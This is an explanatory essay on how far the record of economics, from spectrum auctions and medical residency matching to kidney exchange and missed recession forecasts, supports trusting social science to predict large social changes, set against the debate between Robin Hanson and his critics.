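# Does the record of economics show how well social science can predict large social effects?

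## The question and the terms it needs

Economics is the social science that studies how people produce, trade and share out scarce goods. Economists do two different jobs for governments, writing the rules of particular markets and forecasting what an economy will do or what a policy will do to it. Some of those rules have been famous successes and some of the forecasts famous failures, and people have drawn opposite lessons from this record about how far to trust social science on changes that affect a whole society.

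An auction held in 2026 shows the first job going well. On June 23 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the airwaves, finished selling 200 licences for mobile-phone frequencies. Seven bidders bought them all for about $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Winslow (2026), in *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction*, reported that the bidding beat expectations. Under the rules in the FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025), bidders compete over many rounds for specific licences, and the price of a licence rises as long as more than one bidder wants it. This format descends from one that the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson invented for the FCC in the 1990s, which offers all the licences at once and lets the bids climb from a low start (Stanford University, 2020).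 The agency first used it in 1994, having previously assigned licences through applications and lotteries.

Economists have done worse at forecasting. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined forecasts of national output in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally sensed that a recession year would differ from other years, but they misjudged the depth of the recession by a wide margin until the year was almost over. In *Progress in Economics*, the philosophers Alexandrova and Northcott find a similar split within microeconomics, the study of individual choices and markets. They write that its models have a "famously spotty predictive record", yet economists have used them to build institutions that work reliably.

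The inference that this record invites has three steps:

1. Economics has some record of success.
2. Economics belongs to social science.
3. So the record of economics tells us how far to trust social science about large changes.

A pessimist can make the same argument from the missed recessions and conclude that social science deserves very little trust. Both versions have the same weaknesses. "Some record of success" doesn't specify what economists succeeded at, and a market for radio licences is very different from, say, the abolition of a pension system. The second step is true but adds little support, because success in one social science doesn't show that the others can predict well. And the conclusion is about large changes, while most of the successes people cite are small in scope. The inference still has some value, but anyone who makes it has to say which record they mean, what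 it is a record of, and what they are comparing it with.

### Base rates and reference classes

A *base rate* is the share of past cases of a given kind that turned out a given way, used as a first estimate for a new case. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen might learn that seven of the last ten kitchens on their street ran over budget. Before they look at their builder's quote, 70% is a sensible first guess at the chance that they will overspend too.

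The ten kitchens are the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. The couple could instead have counted every job their builder has done, or every renovation of a house as old as theirs, and each might have given a different base rate. Choosing the class is the hard part, and it is harder in social science than in home renovation.

A base rate also has to include failures, because it is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Estimating how often economists get a large reform right therefore requires finding the reforms they got wrong as well as the famous successes, including the failures that nobody wrote up.

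### Mechanism design

The best-known successes come from *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Eric Maskin shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work that helped found the field. In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) wrote that most economic theory starts from an existing institution and tries to explain or forecast its outcomes, while a mechanism designer starts from the desired outcome and works back to an institution that would deliver it.

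Maskin's *Nobel by Design* gives the everyday example of a parent dividing a cake between two children. The parent wants each child to think their own piece is at least as big as the other's, but cannot know how the cake looks to either of them. So one child cuts and the other chooses. The cutter has every reason to make pieces they consider equal, and the chooser takes whichever looks bigger, so the parent reaches the goal without learning what the children think.

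Private knowledge is the difficulty in the grown-up cases too. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives the instance of buyers and sellers who haggle so hard that they fail to trade at all. Maskin's lecture works through a slightly harder case, which is worth following because it shows where prediction enters. An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. They know whether the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the authority does not. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

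| Who, and in which state | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, state 1 | gas | oil | coal | nuclear |
| Bob, state 1 | nuclear | oil | coal | gas |
| Alice, state 2 | nuclear | gas | coal | oil |
| Bob, state 2 | oil | gas | coal | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that is first or second on both lists, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks Alice and Bob which state holds, picks the fuel for that state if their answers agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1". The authority therefore tosses the coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

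Suppose Alice picks Top or Bottom while Bob picks Left or Right. Top-Left gives oil, Top-Right coal, Bottom-Left nuclear power and Bottom-Right gas. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice does better with Top when Bob picks Left, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob does better with Right when Alice picks Bottom, so they get gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both states without knowing which state it is in.

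The design depends on a forecast that Alice and Bob will each see what serves them and do it. The forecast covers only two people and four possible outcomes, under rules that the forecaster wrote. A large part of the dispute is over whether success at this kind of forecast is any evidence that social science can predict what happens in a society whose rules nobody wrote.

### Effects on a whole system

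If a city gives a hundred poor tenants £200 a month towards their rent, each will be roughly £200 a month better off. If it gives the same sum to every poor tenant in the city, thousands of people will look for better flats, and landlords will raise rents, including for tenants who receive nothing.

The *system-wide effect* is the total effect of the change on the whole economy or society, including the responses of people it did not target. In this example, it covers the tenants who got the money, those who did not, the landlords and the taxpayers. The *general-equilibrium effect* is the part of that total that arises because prices, wages and other people's behaviour adjust. Here it comes through higher rents, and it barely shows in the first hundred tenants.

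The gap between a policy's estimated effect and its effect on a whole country can be very large. Heckman, Lochner and Taber explain in *General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* that economists usually estimate what cheaper college would do by comparing places with different tuition fees, then apply the answer to a whole country. But a national subsidy that produces many more graduates also lowers what graduates' skills earn, which gives the next school-leavers less reason to enrol, and the subsidy has to be funded through taxes. With those adjustments in their model, the three economists found an effect on enrolment about ten times smaller than the usual studies reported. That figure comes from a simulation rather than an actual national fee cut, so its exact size depends on the model. The mismatch behind it exists whatever the model, because such policies are national while the methods for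 judging them leave out the price changes that a national policy causes, as Heckman, Lochner and Taber point out in *Human Capital Formation and General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1999).

### Two kinds of forecast

A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of the difference a stated change will make, compared with not making it. An *unconditional forecast* is a prediction of what will happen, whatever the causes.

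"A 10% tariff on imported bicycles will make them 8% more expensive than they would otherwise have been" is a conditional forecast. It can be right even if a fall in the price of aluminium makes bicycles cheaper that year. "Inflation will be 3% next year" is an unconditional forecast. To get it right, a forecaster has to be right, or lucky, about oil, harvests, wages, the central bank and any war that breaks out.

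The conditional forecast is therefore easier to make but much harder to check. A statistics office will publish next year's inflation, but nobody will ever observe what bicycles would have cost without the tariff. Researchers have to find a substitute for what they can't observe, and the best-known way is a *randomised trial*, which assigns a treatment by chance so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment. Nobody can do this with a whole country's tariff. So the forecasts that are easiest to score are mostly not the ones a government needs when choosing a policy.

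A missed recession is a failure of unconditional forecasting, and on its own it is weak evidence against a conditional forecast, such as one of what a tariff does. Social scientists may be able to explain a phenomenon and still not know how to predict its next steps, according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview from the University of Waterloo. The two kinds of forecast do depend on each other, though. In a passage from his book on the far future, reproduced by Econlib, the economist Robin Hanson argues that it is hard to say usefully which way to push the future without some idea of where it would go otherwise. The bigger the change, the more a conditional forecast has to account for. A forecast of what a bicycle tariff does can treat the rest of the economy as given, but a forecast of what abolishing income tax does cannot.

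### Four meanings of success

People who call a piece of economics successful may mean that *the designed institution worked*. Maskin gives two tests for an auction: whether the goods went to the bidders who value them most, and whether the seller raised as much money as possible. The first is harder to check than the second because bidders keep their valuations to themselves. Alexandrova and Northcott report that analysts of the US auctions relied instead on indirect signs, such as how little the winners resold afterwards. The verdict can also change with time. The 200 licences on sale in 2026 were available because bidders in the FCC's 2014 auction had defaulted on them or withdrawn their bids, and they had sat unused ever since.

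Alvin Roth, an economist who redesigned the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals, uses the survival of such systems as evidence. After the hiring of young doctors in Britain's National Health Service broke down in the 1960s, its regions set up schemes to match doctors with posts, and they chose different procedures. Some produced *stable* matches, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. *What Have We Learned from Market Design?* (Roth 2009) reports that the stable schemes succeeded and survived, while the unstable ones largely failed and the regions abandoned them. The regions differed in other ways too, so Roth and John Kagel ran the Edinburgh scheme (stable) and the Newcastle scheme (unstable) in a laboratory with everything else held equal. The difference in procedure was enough to explain why one succeeded and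 the other failed. This is better evidence than a single auction that went well, because it includes the failures.

Success can also mean predicting *the direction of an effect* correctly or, more demandingly, *its size*. The recession forecasters in An and colleagues' study had some idea of the direction but were badly wrong about the size. Size matters to a government weighing costs against benefits, because a tenfold error in the predicted number of extra students can mean that a policy that looked good is a waste of money, even though enrolment rose. Direction can be hard to predict too. When two effects oppose each other, the direction of the total depends on their sizes. In an auction with open bids, for instance, bidders can see what rivals think a licence is worth and so have less fear of overpaying, which raises revenue, but they can also collude more easily, which lowers it. Alexandrova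 and Northcott note that theory identified both effects but not which was stronger.

Or success can mean that *the forecast beat a naive benchmark*, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the past average". A forecast of 3% inflation looks good if inflation turns out to be 3.1%, but if it was also 3.1% the year before, "no change" would have been more accurate. In a country that has a recession one year in ten, someone who predicts "no recession" every January will be right nine times out of ten without helping anyone tell which years will have a recession. Beating a naive benchmark is harder than beating random chance. In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson accuses a critic of thinking that social science cannot beat random chance.

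The same case can count as a success under one meaning and a failure under another. The 2026 auction worked as an institution, since it sold every licence, but forecasts of its revenue were too low.

### Three positions

The first position is that economics shows social systems can be predicted. Hanson holds this view. He describes social science as "an ability to predict social outcomes" and suspects that critics mostly object to forecasts they dislike. The second is that the successes of economics were engineered and do not transfer. Alexandrova and Northcott argue that laboratory testing, as much as theory, made the spectrum auctions work, and that the progress is piecemeal, as in engineering. The third is that auctions are the wrong comparison, and that anyone judging a proposal to change a whole society should look at how earlier large social programmes turned out.

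They part on these points:

- whether an institution that works is evidence that its designers can predict, or only that they tested it well;
- whether a finding from a small or controlled setting holds once a change reaches everybody and prices adjust;
- whether economics is typical of social science, or better or worse than the rest of it;
- which past cases belong in the reference class for a change that nobody has tried;
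- whether getting the direction right is enough to act on, or a decision needs the size as well.

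## The view that economics shows social systems can be predicted

Robin Hanson came to the view that social science can predict after studying physics and working in computer research. In *Social Scientists Know Lots*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recalls once sharing the usual belief among hard scientists that nobody knows much about society. When he sought credentials in social science, he chose experimental economics, which tests economic theories on people in laboratories, because he thought it was the only social science a hard scientist could trust. His studies at Caltech soon convinced him that social scientists know a great deal.

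### Hanson's argument

Hanson applies that knowledge to technologies that do not exist yet. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a 2012 talk, he considers a computer copy of a human brain that can do any job the original person could do. He asks what standard economics implies if such copies become cheap, assuming competitive markets with little regulation, where he says economists are "pretty reliable at predictions". Factories could make substitutes for workers as fast as they make machines, so the labour supply would grow very quickly and wages would fall to the cost of running a copy. He calls this prediction very robust and says only drastic worldwide intervention could prevent the outcome.

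The argument assumes that economists predict well in competitive markets, that the regularities they rely on would survive the new technology, and that technologists can supply the facts about it. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson would have economists defer to technologists on what is feasible and at what cost. The resulting forecast is conditional, and Hanson limits it to the world after the transition has settled down. People deciding whether to allow a technology would also care a good deal about the transition.

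Many readers rejected the very attempt to make such forecasts. More than 150 people commented on drafts of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on this subject, and he sorts their complaints in its *Finale*. Some doubted that anyone can estimate a technology's social consequences decades ahead. Others thought human behaviour inscrutable, and a few were offended by the idea of forecasting it because they thought this denied free will.

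Hanson answers this kind of critic most fully in his reply to Nikola Danaylov, a podcast host who calls himself Socrates and who interviewed him in *Robin Hanson (part 2)* (2013). Hanson reconstructs Danaylov's case in four steps:

1. Social outcomes depend on billions of individual choices.
2. Ethical and political considerations bear on those choices.
3. People are free to act on such considerations.
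4. So nobody can predict social outcomes better than random chance.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because free choices can be predictable in aggregate. A registrar can estimate how many couples will marry next year, although any of them could call it off. Hanson adds that Danaylov had done about 90 interviews about the future and must have accepted many forecasts that depended on human choices. He infers that Danaylov dislikes this forecast because it describes a more unequal world, and would not have objected to a hopeful one.

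That inference is weaker than the rebuttal before it. In the passage Hanson quotes, Danaylov complains that no social science could *justify* policies that are fundamentally ethical and political, which is an objection to recommending policies, not to forecasting. Other critics don't fit the diagnosis either. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, accepts social science but still puts Hanson's accuracy at about the 20th percentile of what tenured social scientists would achieve on the same task. He argues that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory covers this. In a review on Paul Musgrave's website, the reviewer argues that Hanson underestimates the chance of war and of coercive states, and so wants a darker forecast.

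Hanson argues that social scientists have a poor reputation, despite how much they know, because the public mostly doesn't hear what they know. In *Re: Social Science Fiction?*, a 1999 email, he wrote that economists have had "powerful empirical success" when talking among themselves, but that advocates can always find a respected economist to say what they want said. An astronomer who says they can build a better telescope may have to build it, whereas an economist who tells a legislature how to design health insurance rarely answers for the result. Hanson expects better work from economists when a firm hires them to design its own insurance scheme. This may well be right, but it means that the good record comes from private discussions and work for firms, which outsiders can't inspect.

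Good Authority's *What Can Social Science Tell Us?* (2008) quotes a reply to Hanson from the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman looks for visible products of social science to compare with vaccines, fertilisers and laptops, and finds the list thin, though he includes a clever way of auctioning radio frequencies. A better answer to Gelman, and the best evidence for Hanson's side, comes from markets in which price does not decide who gets what.

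### Stable matching

Alvin Roth's Nobel lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Market Design* (2012), describes *matching markets*, in which you can't simply choose what you want because you also have to be chosen. His example is Stanford University, which keeps its fees low enough to attract far more applicants than it can take and then selects among them, instead of raising fees until just enough students still want to come. The market for doctors' first jobs is also a matching market.

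In a *stable* matching, no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they have, and nobody has a partner they would rather do without. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a stable matching exists in any simple market of this kind, whatever preferences the two sides have. They proved it by giving a procedure that finds one, called *deferred acceptance*. The preferences below come from an example in Roth's *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007), with doctors and hospitals in place of his men and women. Each hospital has one post.

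| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Harbour | City | Moor |
| Beth | City | Harbour | Moor |
| Carl | City | Harbour | Moor |
| City Hospital | Amir | Beth | Carl |
| Harbour Hospital | Carl | Amir | Beth |
| Moor Hospital | Amir | Beth | Carl |

Doctors apply in order of preference. A hospital holds the best application it has had so far, without accepting it, and rejects the rest.

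1. Amir applies to Harbour, and Beth and Carl apply to City. City holds Beth and rejects Carl.
2. Carl applies to Harbour, which prefers him to Amir and rejects Amir.
3. Amir applies to City, which prefers him to Beth and rejects Beth.
4. Beth applies to Harbour, which prefers Carl and rejects her.
5. Beth applies to Moor, which has no other applicant.

No doctor has any applications left to make, so the hospitals accept the doctors they are holding. Amir goes to City, Carl to Harbour and Beth to Moor. Beth would prefer either of the other hospitals, but both turned her down for someone they like better. The same is true of any doctor who doesn't get a hospital they prefer, so the procedure always ends in a stable matching.

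An administrator could give Amir and Carl their first choices by swapping them, and Beth would be no worse off. But City would then have Carl and Beth would be at Moor, although City and Beth would prefer each other. They could undo the arrangement by agreeing to match with each other. The theory therefore predicts that if a scheme keeps producing pairs like Beth and City, people will start to make their own deals outside it.

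The result also depends on which side applies. When more than one stable matching exists, the procedure gives each member of the applying side the best partner they could have in any of them. Members of that side also never do worse by listing their true preferences. Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure can guarantee both a stable matching and that nobody on either side will lose by being truthful.

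### Which clearinghouses lasted

American hospitals ran into this problem long before there was a theory of it. From about 1900 they competed for new doctors by making offers slightly earlier than their rivals, and by 1940 they were hiring students two years before graduation. Roth describes a student who takes a surgical post because she got an A in anatomy, then learns a year later that she faints at the sight of blood. In 1945 the medical schools stopped the early hiring by withholding transcripts and references until a set date. Hospitals then had to keep offers open for ten days, so students held an offer from their third choice while they waited to hear from their second, and the last day was chaotic. Shortening the period to eight days didn't help, and by 1950 the hospitals thought even twelve hours was too long.

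In the early 1950s the hospitals, schools and students set up a central clearinghouse that collected hospitals' and students' rankings of each other and used them to assign students to hospitals. It was voluntary, and soon nearly everyone used it. Roth showed in 1984 that its procedure was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals applying. The participants had developed the procedure, partly by trial and error, about ten years before Gale and Shapley published the algorithm. Economists explained only later why the original American match had worked, so they can't claim it as a prediction.

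The explanation implied that clearinghouses with unstable procedures should do worse. Britain's regional schemes for new doctors made it possible to test this, and the stable ones mostly outlived the others. Roth's *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry-Level Labor Markets* (1991), the original study, covers seven regional markets and limits the result to those where participants could act on the instabilities. There, unstable schemes "fared no better than the decentralized markets they replaced". An unstable scheme can therefore last if doctors and hospitals have no practical way of dealing outside it, so a forecaster needs to know whether they have one, as well as what procedure the scheme uses. Seven histories studied after the event would be weak evidence without Roth and Kagel's laboratory comparison.

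The American market for new gastroenterologists fits the theory less well. It had a stable clearinghouse from 1986, but stability was not enough to save it, and it collapsed in the late 1990s (Niederle and Roth 2007, *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse*). In *The Collapse of a Medical Labor Clearinghouse*, McKinney, Niederle and Roth traced the failure to 1996, when applicants' demand for these posts fell unexpectedly. In their laboratory version, a fall in demand destroyed the match only when employers noticed it before the applicants did. That explains both this collapse and why such collapses are rare, but the explanation again came after the event. One later finding does support the theory. In *Unraveling Reduces the Scope of an Entry Level Labor Market*, Niederle and Roth found that gastroenterologists moved between hospitals more while the clearinghouse ran than before it existed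 or after it had gone.

The other case that doesn't fit is the market for law clerks to US federal judges, where offers have come earlier and earlier despite several attempts at reform. Kominers, Teytelboym and Crawford (2017), in *An Invitation to Market Design*, blame the judges' power to help or harm a clerk's career, which makes few clerks willing to turn down an early offer. They concede that nobody yet knows exactly when a stable procedure will get everyone to participate.

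### The redesign of the residency match

By the mid-1990s many American medical students believed that the match, by then called the National Resident Matching Program, favoured hospitals, and that an applicant could gain by submitting a false ranking. Married couples tended to stay out of the match because they wanted two jobs near each other, and an earlier attempt to accommodate them had produced unstable results. In 1995 the programme's board hired Roth to design a new procedure.

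In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, Roth and Peranson (1999) say that none of the existing theorems applied directly to this market, because the theorems assume that no applicant needs two positions and no couples look for jobs together. With couples in the market, a stable matching may not even exist. Roth and Peranson therefore ran the old and new procedures on the rankings that applicants and hospitals had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Letting the applicants apply first helped them and hurt the hospitals, as the simple theory implied, but the differences were tiny. Applicants and hospitals also rarely had a chance to gain by lying about their preferences. Both effects were small because each applicant interviews at only a few hospitals, which leaves very few stable matchings to choose between.

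The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect but was little help in predicting its size, which had to come from the data. Roth and Peranson compare this to building a suspension bridge, where Newton's physics gives the curve of the cables but the engineer also has to know about metal fatigue, soil and wind.

The new procedure first ran in March 1998. By 2009, according to Roth, more than three dozen other labour markets had adopted the design. Kominers and colleagues report that by 2017 the programme covered more than 31,000 posts and had found a stable matching every year. The theory's prediction that applicants would rank truthfully has done less well. Applicants have almost nothing to gain from a false ranking, but Kominers and colleagues cite evidence that some still try one.

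In 2002 former residents brought an antitrust suit claiming that the match held down young doctors' pay. Roth and Muriel Niederle found no difference in wages between medical specialties that used a match and those that did not. This comparison, which covers only one profession, is about as close as the evidence from matching comes to a general-equilibrium effect.

### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange is better evidence of foresight, because the economists made their forecast before the institution existed. Many patients with kidney failure have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney, but their body would reject it. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, so the pairs have to find each other without using prices.

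Before December 2004, the 14 transplant centres of New England had carried out a total of five kidney exchanges. Roth attributes this mostly to missing information, because doctors sent incompatible donors home and often kept no record of them. In 2004 he and two colleagues calculated that a clearinghouse with a database of patients and their incompatible donors could substantially increase the number of transplants. They sent the paper to kidney surgeons, and a conversation over lunch with one of them led to the New England Program for Kidney Exchange.

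The paper had allowed a ring of any number of pairs, with each donor giving to the next patient along, but the surgeons limited the programme to two-way swaps at first. All the operations in a ring had to happen at once, since a donor might back out after their own relative had received a kidney. Two pairs need four operating rooms and surgical teams, and three pairs need six. Later, the designers also had to make it safe for transplant centres to take part.

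Kidney exchange addresses a small part of a very large shortage. In 2006, over 70,000 patients in the United States were waiting for a kidney from a dead donor. Surgeons transplanted fewer than 11,000 such kidneys, and another 6,428 from living donors. Around 5,000 patients died waiting that year or became too sick for the operation. In Britain, over 6,000 people were waiting, and they received 1,240 kidneys from dead donors and 590 from living donors. The economists had predicted a gain in transplants under rules that surgeons would accept, and their model did not depend on ending the shortage.

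### Treatment and prognosis

Holders of this view answer the complaint about missed recessions separately, by arguing that people judge economists on the wrong task. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in October 2023, agrees that the forecasting record is dismal. Economists failed to foresee any of the recent American recessions, and the one most of them did predict, for 2023, had not arrived. He isn't ashamed of this record, and compares economists to structural engineers, who are asked to find the cracks in a bridge and prop it up, not to predict when it will collapse. He also thinks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would usually prevent any recession it foresaw.

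The writer Tim Harford makes the same point by comparing economists to dentists, whom we expect to save our teeth, not to predict when they will fall out. By this argument, economists should be judged on forecasts of the form "if the Fed does X, we will observe outcome Y", in the words of one of Sumner's readers. A reader of Overcoming Bias goes further and would have the profession expel anyone who forecasts the economic "weather".

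The distinction is sound and excuses some failures, but it doesn't show that economics has had any successes. People trust doctors' treatments because trials have compared treated patients with untreated ones, and no such comparison exists for most large economic policies. Sumner offers one piece of evidence, that American recessions have become rarer since 1982, but a before-and-after comparison in a single country can't show how much of the change is due to economists. Another of his readers, Richard Fulmer, objects that engineers look for cracks only because they already know that cracks come before a collapse. Economists disagree about which warning signs matter, and they draw opposite policy recommendations from rival models.

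The defence can also be abused. A third reader asked whether the forecast of a 2023 recession might count as correct because the Fed had prevented the recession. It could count only if the forecasters said beforehand what the Fed would have to do. The Lowy Institute's *On forecasting (or, why economics is not like dentistry)* (2014) opposes this kind of excuse by defending forecasters' record, replying to Harford that they do see ordinary recessions coming.

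### A few enforceable rules

A sceptic can accept everything above about clearinghouses for doctors and kidneys and still argue that they are a special case. Unlike a society, a clearinghouse has only a few rules, which everyone knows and a computer applies.

The reply to the objection about enforcement is strong. The American match began as a voluntary scheme, and Kominers and colleagues stress that designers often work where nobody can compel people to take part. Stability theory is meant to predict whether doctors and hospitals will stay within the rules. Britain's failed schemes had rules too, and people went around them. The theory also applies to markets that nobody designed. The race to hire ever earlier arose without a planner, and economists have since found it in many other markets. Roth points to thirteenth-century English laws against traders who made deals before the market opened.

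The reply is weaker on the number of rules. In the match, each side wants one kind of thing and can rank its choices in a list, and the pay for each post is fixed before the matching starts. Hanson's forecasts can't rely on any of these conditions. He would answer that supply and demand is also simple and general, which is why he starts from competitive markets. But even in the match, where theory was at its best, Roth and Peranson needed five years of real rankings to learn how large the effects would be, and nobody has the rankings of people in a society that does not exist yet.

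## The view that the successes were engineered and do not transfer

Guala (2001), in *Building economic machines*, counts the American spectrum auctions among the few widely admired and copied cases of economic engineering. Alexandrova and Northcott admire them too, but deny that the auctions confirm the economic theory behind them. They argue from the details of how economists, programmers and paid students got the first auctions to work.

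### The auctions of 1994 to 1996

The FCC used to hold hearings to find the most deserving applicant for a licence, but these became slow and political. It then turned to lotteries, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for mobile-phone licences because a winner could make a windfall. In August 1993 Congress gave the agency a year to start holding auctions. According to McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie in *The Greatest Auction in History*, neither the FCC nor the likely bidders knew much about auctions, so both hired academic economists. John McMillan advised the FCC, and Preston McAfee, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson worked for bidders.

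Allocating the licences was hard because the value of each depended on which others its owner held. The FCC had divided the country into 51 large trading areas and those into 492 small ones, with several licences in each. A company that already held a licence for Chicago would pay more for Minneapolis than one that held Atlanta, because it could serve customers across both areas. Officials could not work out the best combinations themselves. One phone company had earlier assembled an odd-looking set of licences in the Southwest that followed the interstate highways.

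All the licences were on sale at once. In each round, companies bid on individual licences and then saw what everyone else had bid. In the next round they could raise their bids by at least a set percentage or switch to other licences. The sale ended when a round brought no new bids on any licence.

The obvious strategy in such an auction is to wait, see what the others will pay and then pick the bargains, but if every company does this, nobody bids. Milgrom and Wilson's solution was the *activity rule*, which requires a company to hold the top bid, or make a new one, on a stated fraction of the licences it hopes to win. With a 50% rule, a company that wants twelve licences has to be active on six.

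The fraction has to rise during the sale. Suppose ten companies each want two licences and only ten are for sale. Under a 50% rule, each company can hold one licence and stop bidding, so prices stall while demand is still twice the supply. The first auctions therefore started at 33%, moved to 67% and finished at 100%. Other rules covered deposits, penalties for withdrawing a bid, discounts for small firms and limits on how much spectrum one company could own in an area. Together, the rules ran to more than 130 pages.

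Bidding opened on July 25, 1994, and the first round drew over $100 million in bids, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The FCC Auctions and the Future of Radio Spectrum Management* (1997). Seven auctions up to 1996 drew about $20 billion in winning bids. Official forecasts had been much lower. *Auctioning the Airwaves* cites a 1992 estimate of $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion and a later White House budget office estimate of $12.6 billion.

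High revenue doesn't prove that the licences went to the companies that could make the best use of them. The low rate of resale is better evidence, and so is the second auction, of thirty paging licences, which McAfee and his co-authors single out. Similar licences sold for similar prices, and bidders assembled four national networks from regional licences. Edward Nik-Khah, whom Alexandrova and Northcott cite as a dissenter, thinks the auctions succeeded only in raising money, and failed to spread ownership or bring wireless services to rural areas as Congress had wanted. Alexandrova and Northcott claim only that the auctions worked better than the alternatives anyone had tried.

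### Three choices that theory did not settle

McAfee and colleagues add one argument for open bids and one for sealed bids to the concerns about overpaying and collusion. In a sealed auction, a strong company faces weaker rivals than a weak company does, so it may bid too low and lose a licence that it values more than its rivals do. Open bidding lets it respond with a higher offer. Sealed bids, however, let a member of a cartel cheat on the others in secret, which helps to break up the cartel. The designers chose open bids and did not expect organised collusion to be a problem. Alexandrova and Northcott complain that McMillan never explained in detail the basis for this judgement about telephone companies.

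Most of the economists at first wanted to sell the licences one after another, as an auction house sells paintings. But suppose a company values two licences at $1 million each on their own and $3 million as a pair. It might pay $2 million for the first, expecting to get the second for $1 million. If the second turns out to be expensive, the company will still pay up to $2 million for it, because completing the pair adds that much value. It could end up paying $4 million for a pair worth $3 million. Auction theorists call this the *exposure problem*. Selling in sequence also meant choosing an order, and any order would favour somebody.

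A *simultaneous sale* reduces the problem by letting companies watch all the prices at once. In practice, though, bidders might lose track of so many licences, a clerical error could lead to a lawsuit, and the sale might never finish. McMillan (1994), in *Selling Spectrum Rights*, presented these choices as questions that auction theory helped to answer. According to Alexandrova and Northcott's account of the article, for this choice the designers added rules for ending the sale and withdrawing bids, judged the complexity manageable and hoped the sale would work.

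Only *package bids*, which are all-or-nothing offers for a set of licences, remove the exposure problem completely, but they create another problem. Say a national company offers $10 million for two regions together, and two local companies value one region each at $6 million. The local companies should win, since the regions are worth $12 million to them. But each would like the other to bid most of the amount needed to beat the national company, and if both stop at $4 million they lose. Whether package bids help or hurt depends on how much more the licences are worth together than separately, which nobody knew. The FCC decided against package bids in 1994. *Veconlab* records that it allowed them in a later auction, after Holt and Goeree, the economists who designed the package rules, had refined those rules in laboratory tests.

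### Who deserves the credit

McAfee and McMillan (1996), in *Analyzing the Airwaves Auction*, called the design a case study in the application of economic theory. They argued that the FCC chose a new format over familiar ones because theorists predicted that it would strengthen bidding and match licences to companies better, and they quoted magazines that hailed a triumph for game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Their claim has some support, since theorists invented the activity rule, but they were also praising their own work. Much of the theory offered in 1993 came from economists whose clients stood to gain from particular rules, and Plott (2017), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, blames "self-interest and fear" for the number of competing designs. McAfee and his co-authors later wrote more modestly that theory is "a guide, not a destination".

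Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, worked on the auctions from the autumn of 1993 and gives much more of the credit to laboratory experiments. He ran small prototype auctions, which he called *test beds*, with real people and real money. In one of these experiments, bidders stayed in an auction after the price had passed what they wanted to pay, only to make a rival pay more, and so risked winning something they didn't want. The resulting price bubble was larger when they could see that rivals were still in. Removing that information from the screen did not always hide it, because bidders in the same room might hear a key click when somebody dropped out, a problem the designers had no theory to predict.

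Plott also found that the effect of a rule depended on the other rules and on the software. This meant that his team could not test the rules one at a time and add up the results. They had to test the whole combination, and test it again after every significant change:

1. Caltech undergraduates took part in mock auctions on the FCC's own software. The experimenters told each of them what every licence was worth to them and paid them accordingly.
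2. The experimenters then paid the same students to try to wreck the auction, for instance by withdrawing and starting to bid again, and to keep diaries of what they did.
3. A separate program repeated all the FCC program's calculations on the data from the mock auctions, to catch errors.

The laboratory work also produced evidence on efficiency. An experimenter knows what each licence is worth to each student, so they can check whether it went to the student who valued it most. Prices in the real auction moved much as they had in mock auctions that ended efficiently, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the real auction was efficient too.

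The FCC had already settled on open bidding without packages by the time of the later experiments, so the experimenters can't take credit for those decisions. The theorists couldn't have known that the full set of rules would work, since nobody had a model of the whole auction. Morett (2019), in *How To Build An Auction Machine*, credits both the experimenters and the theorists.

The theory also assumed rational bidders, and the companies helped to meet that assumption by using expert advisers. Ken Binmore, who helped design Britain's auction of 2000, said that every bidder had a "pet game theorist". Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, concludes that economic rationality is fragile and appears only in the right surroundings. This makes it hard to generalise from auctions to a whole society, where most people have no such adviser.

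### Auctions that failed

In the early 1990s New Zealand sold broadcasting licences in *second-price* auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Theorists like this format because bidders can reasonably bid what they think the licence is worth. But the designers overlooked the possibility that only one person would bid, and set no minimum price. A university student who was the only bidder for a small-town television licence bid $5 and paid nothing.

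When Australia auctioned satellite television licences in 1993, the designers forgot to require a deposit or penalize withdrawal, so bidders put in many bids and then dropped the high ones. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* lists initial winning bids of A$212 million and A$177 million, which fell to final prices of A$117 million and A$77 million. The confusion delayed pay television by nearly a year.

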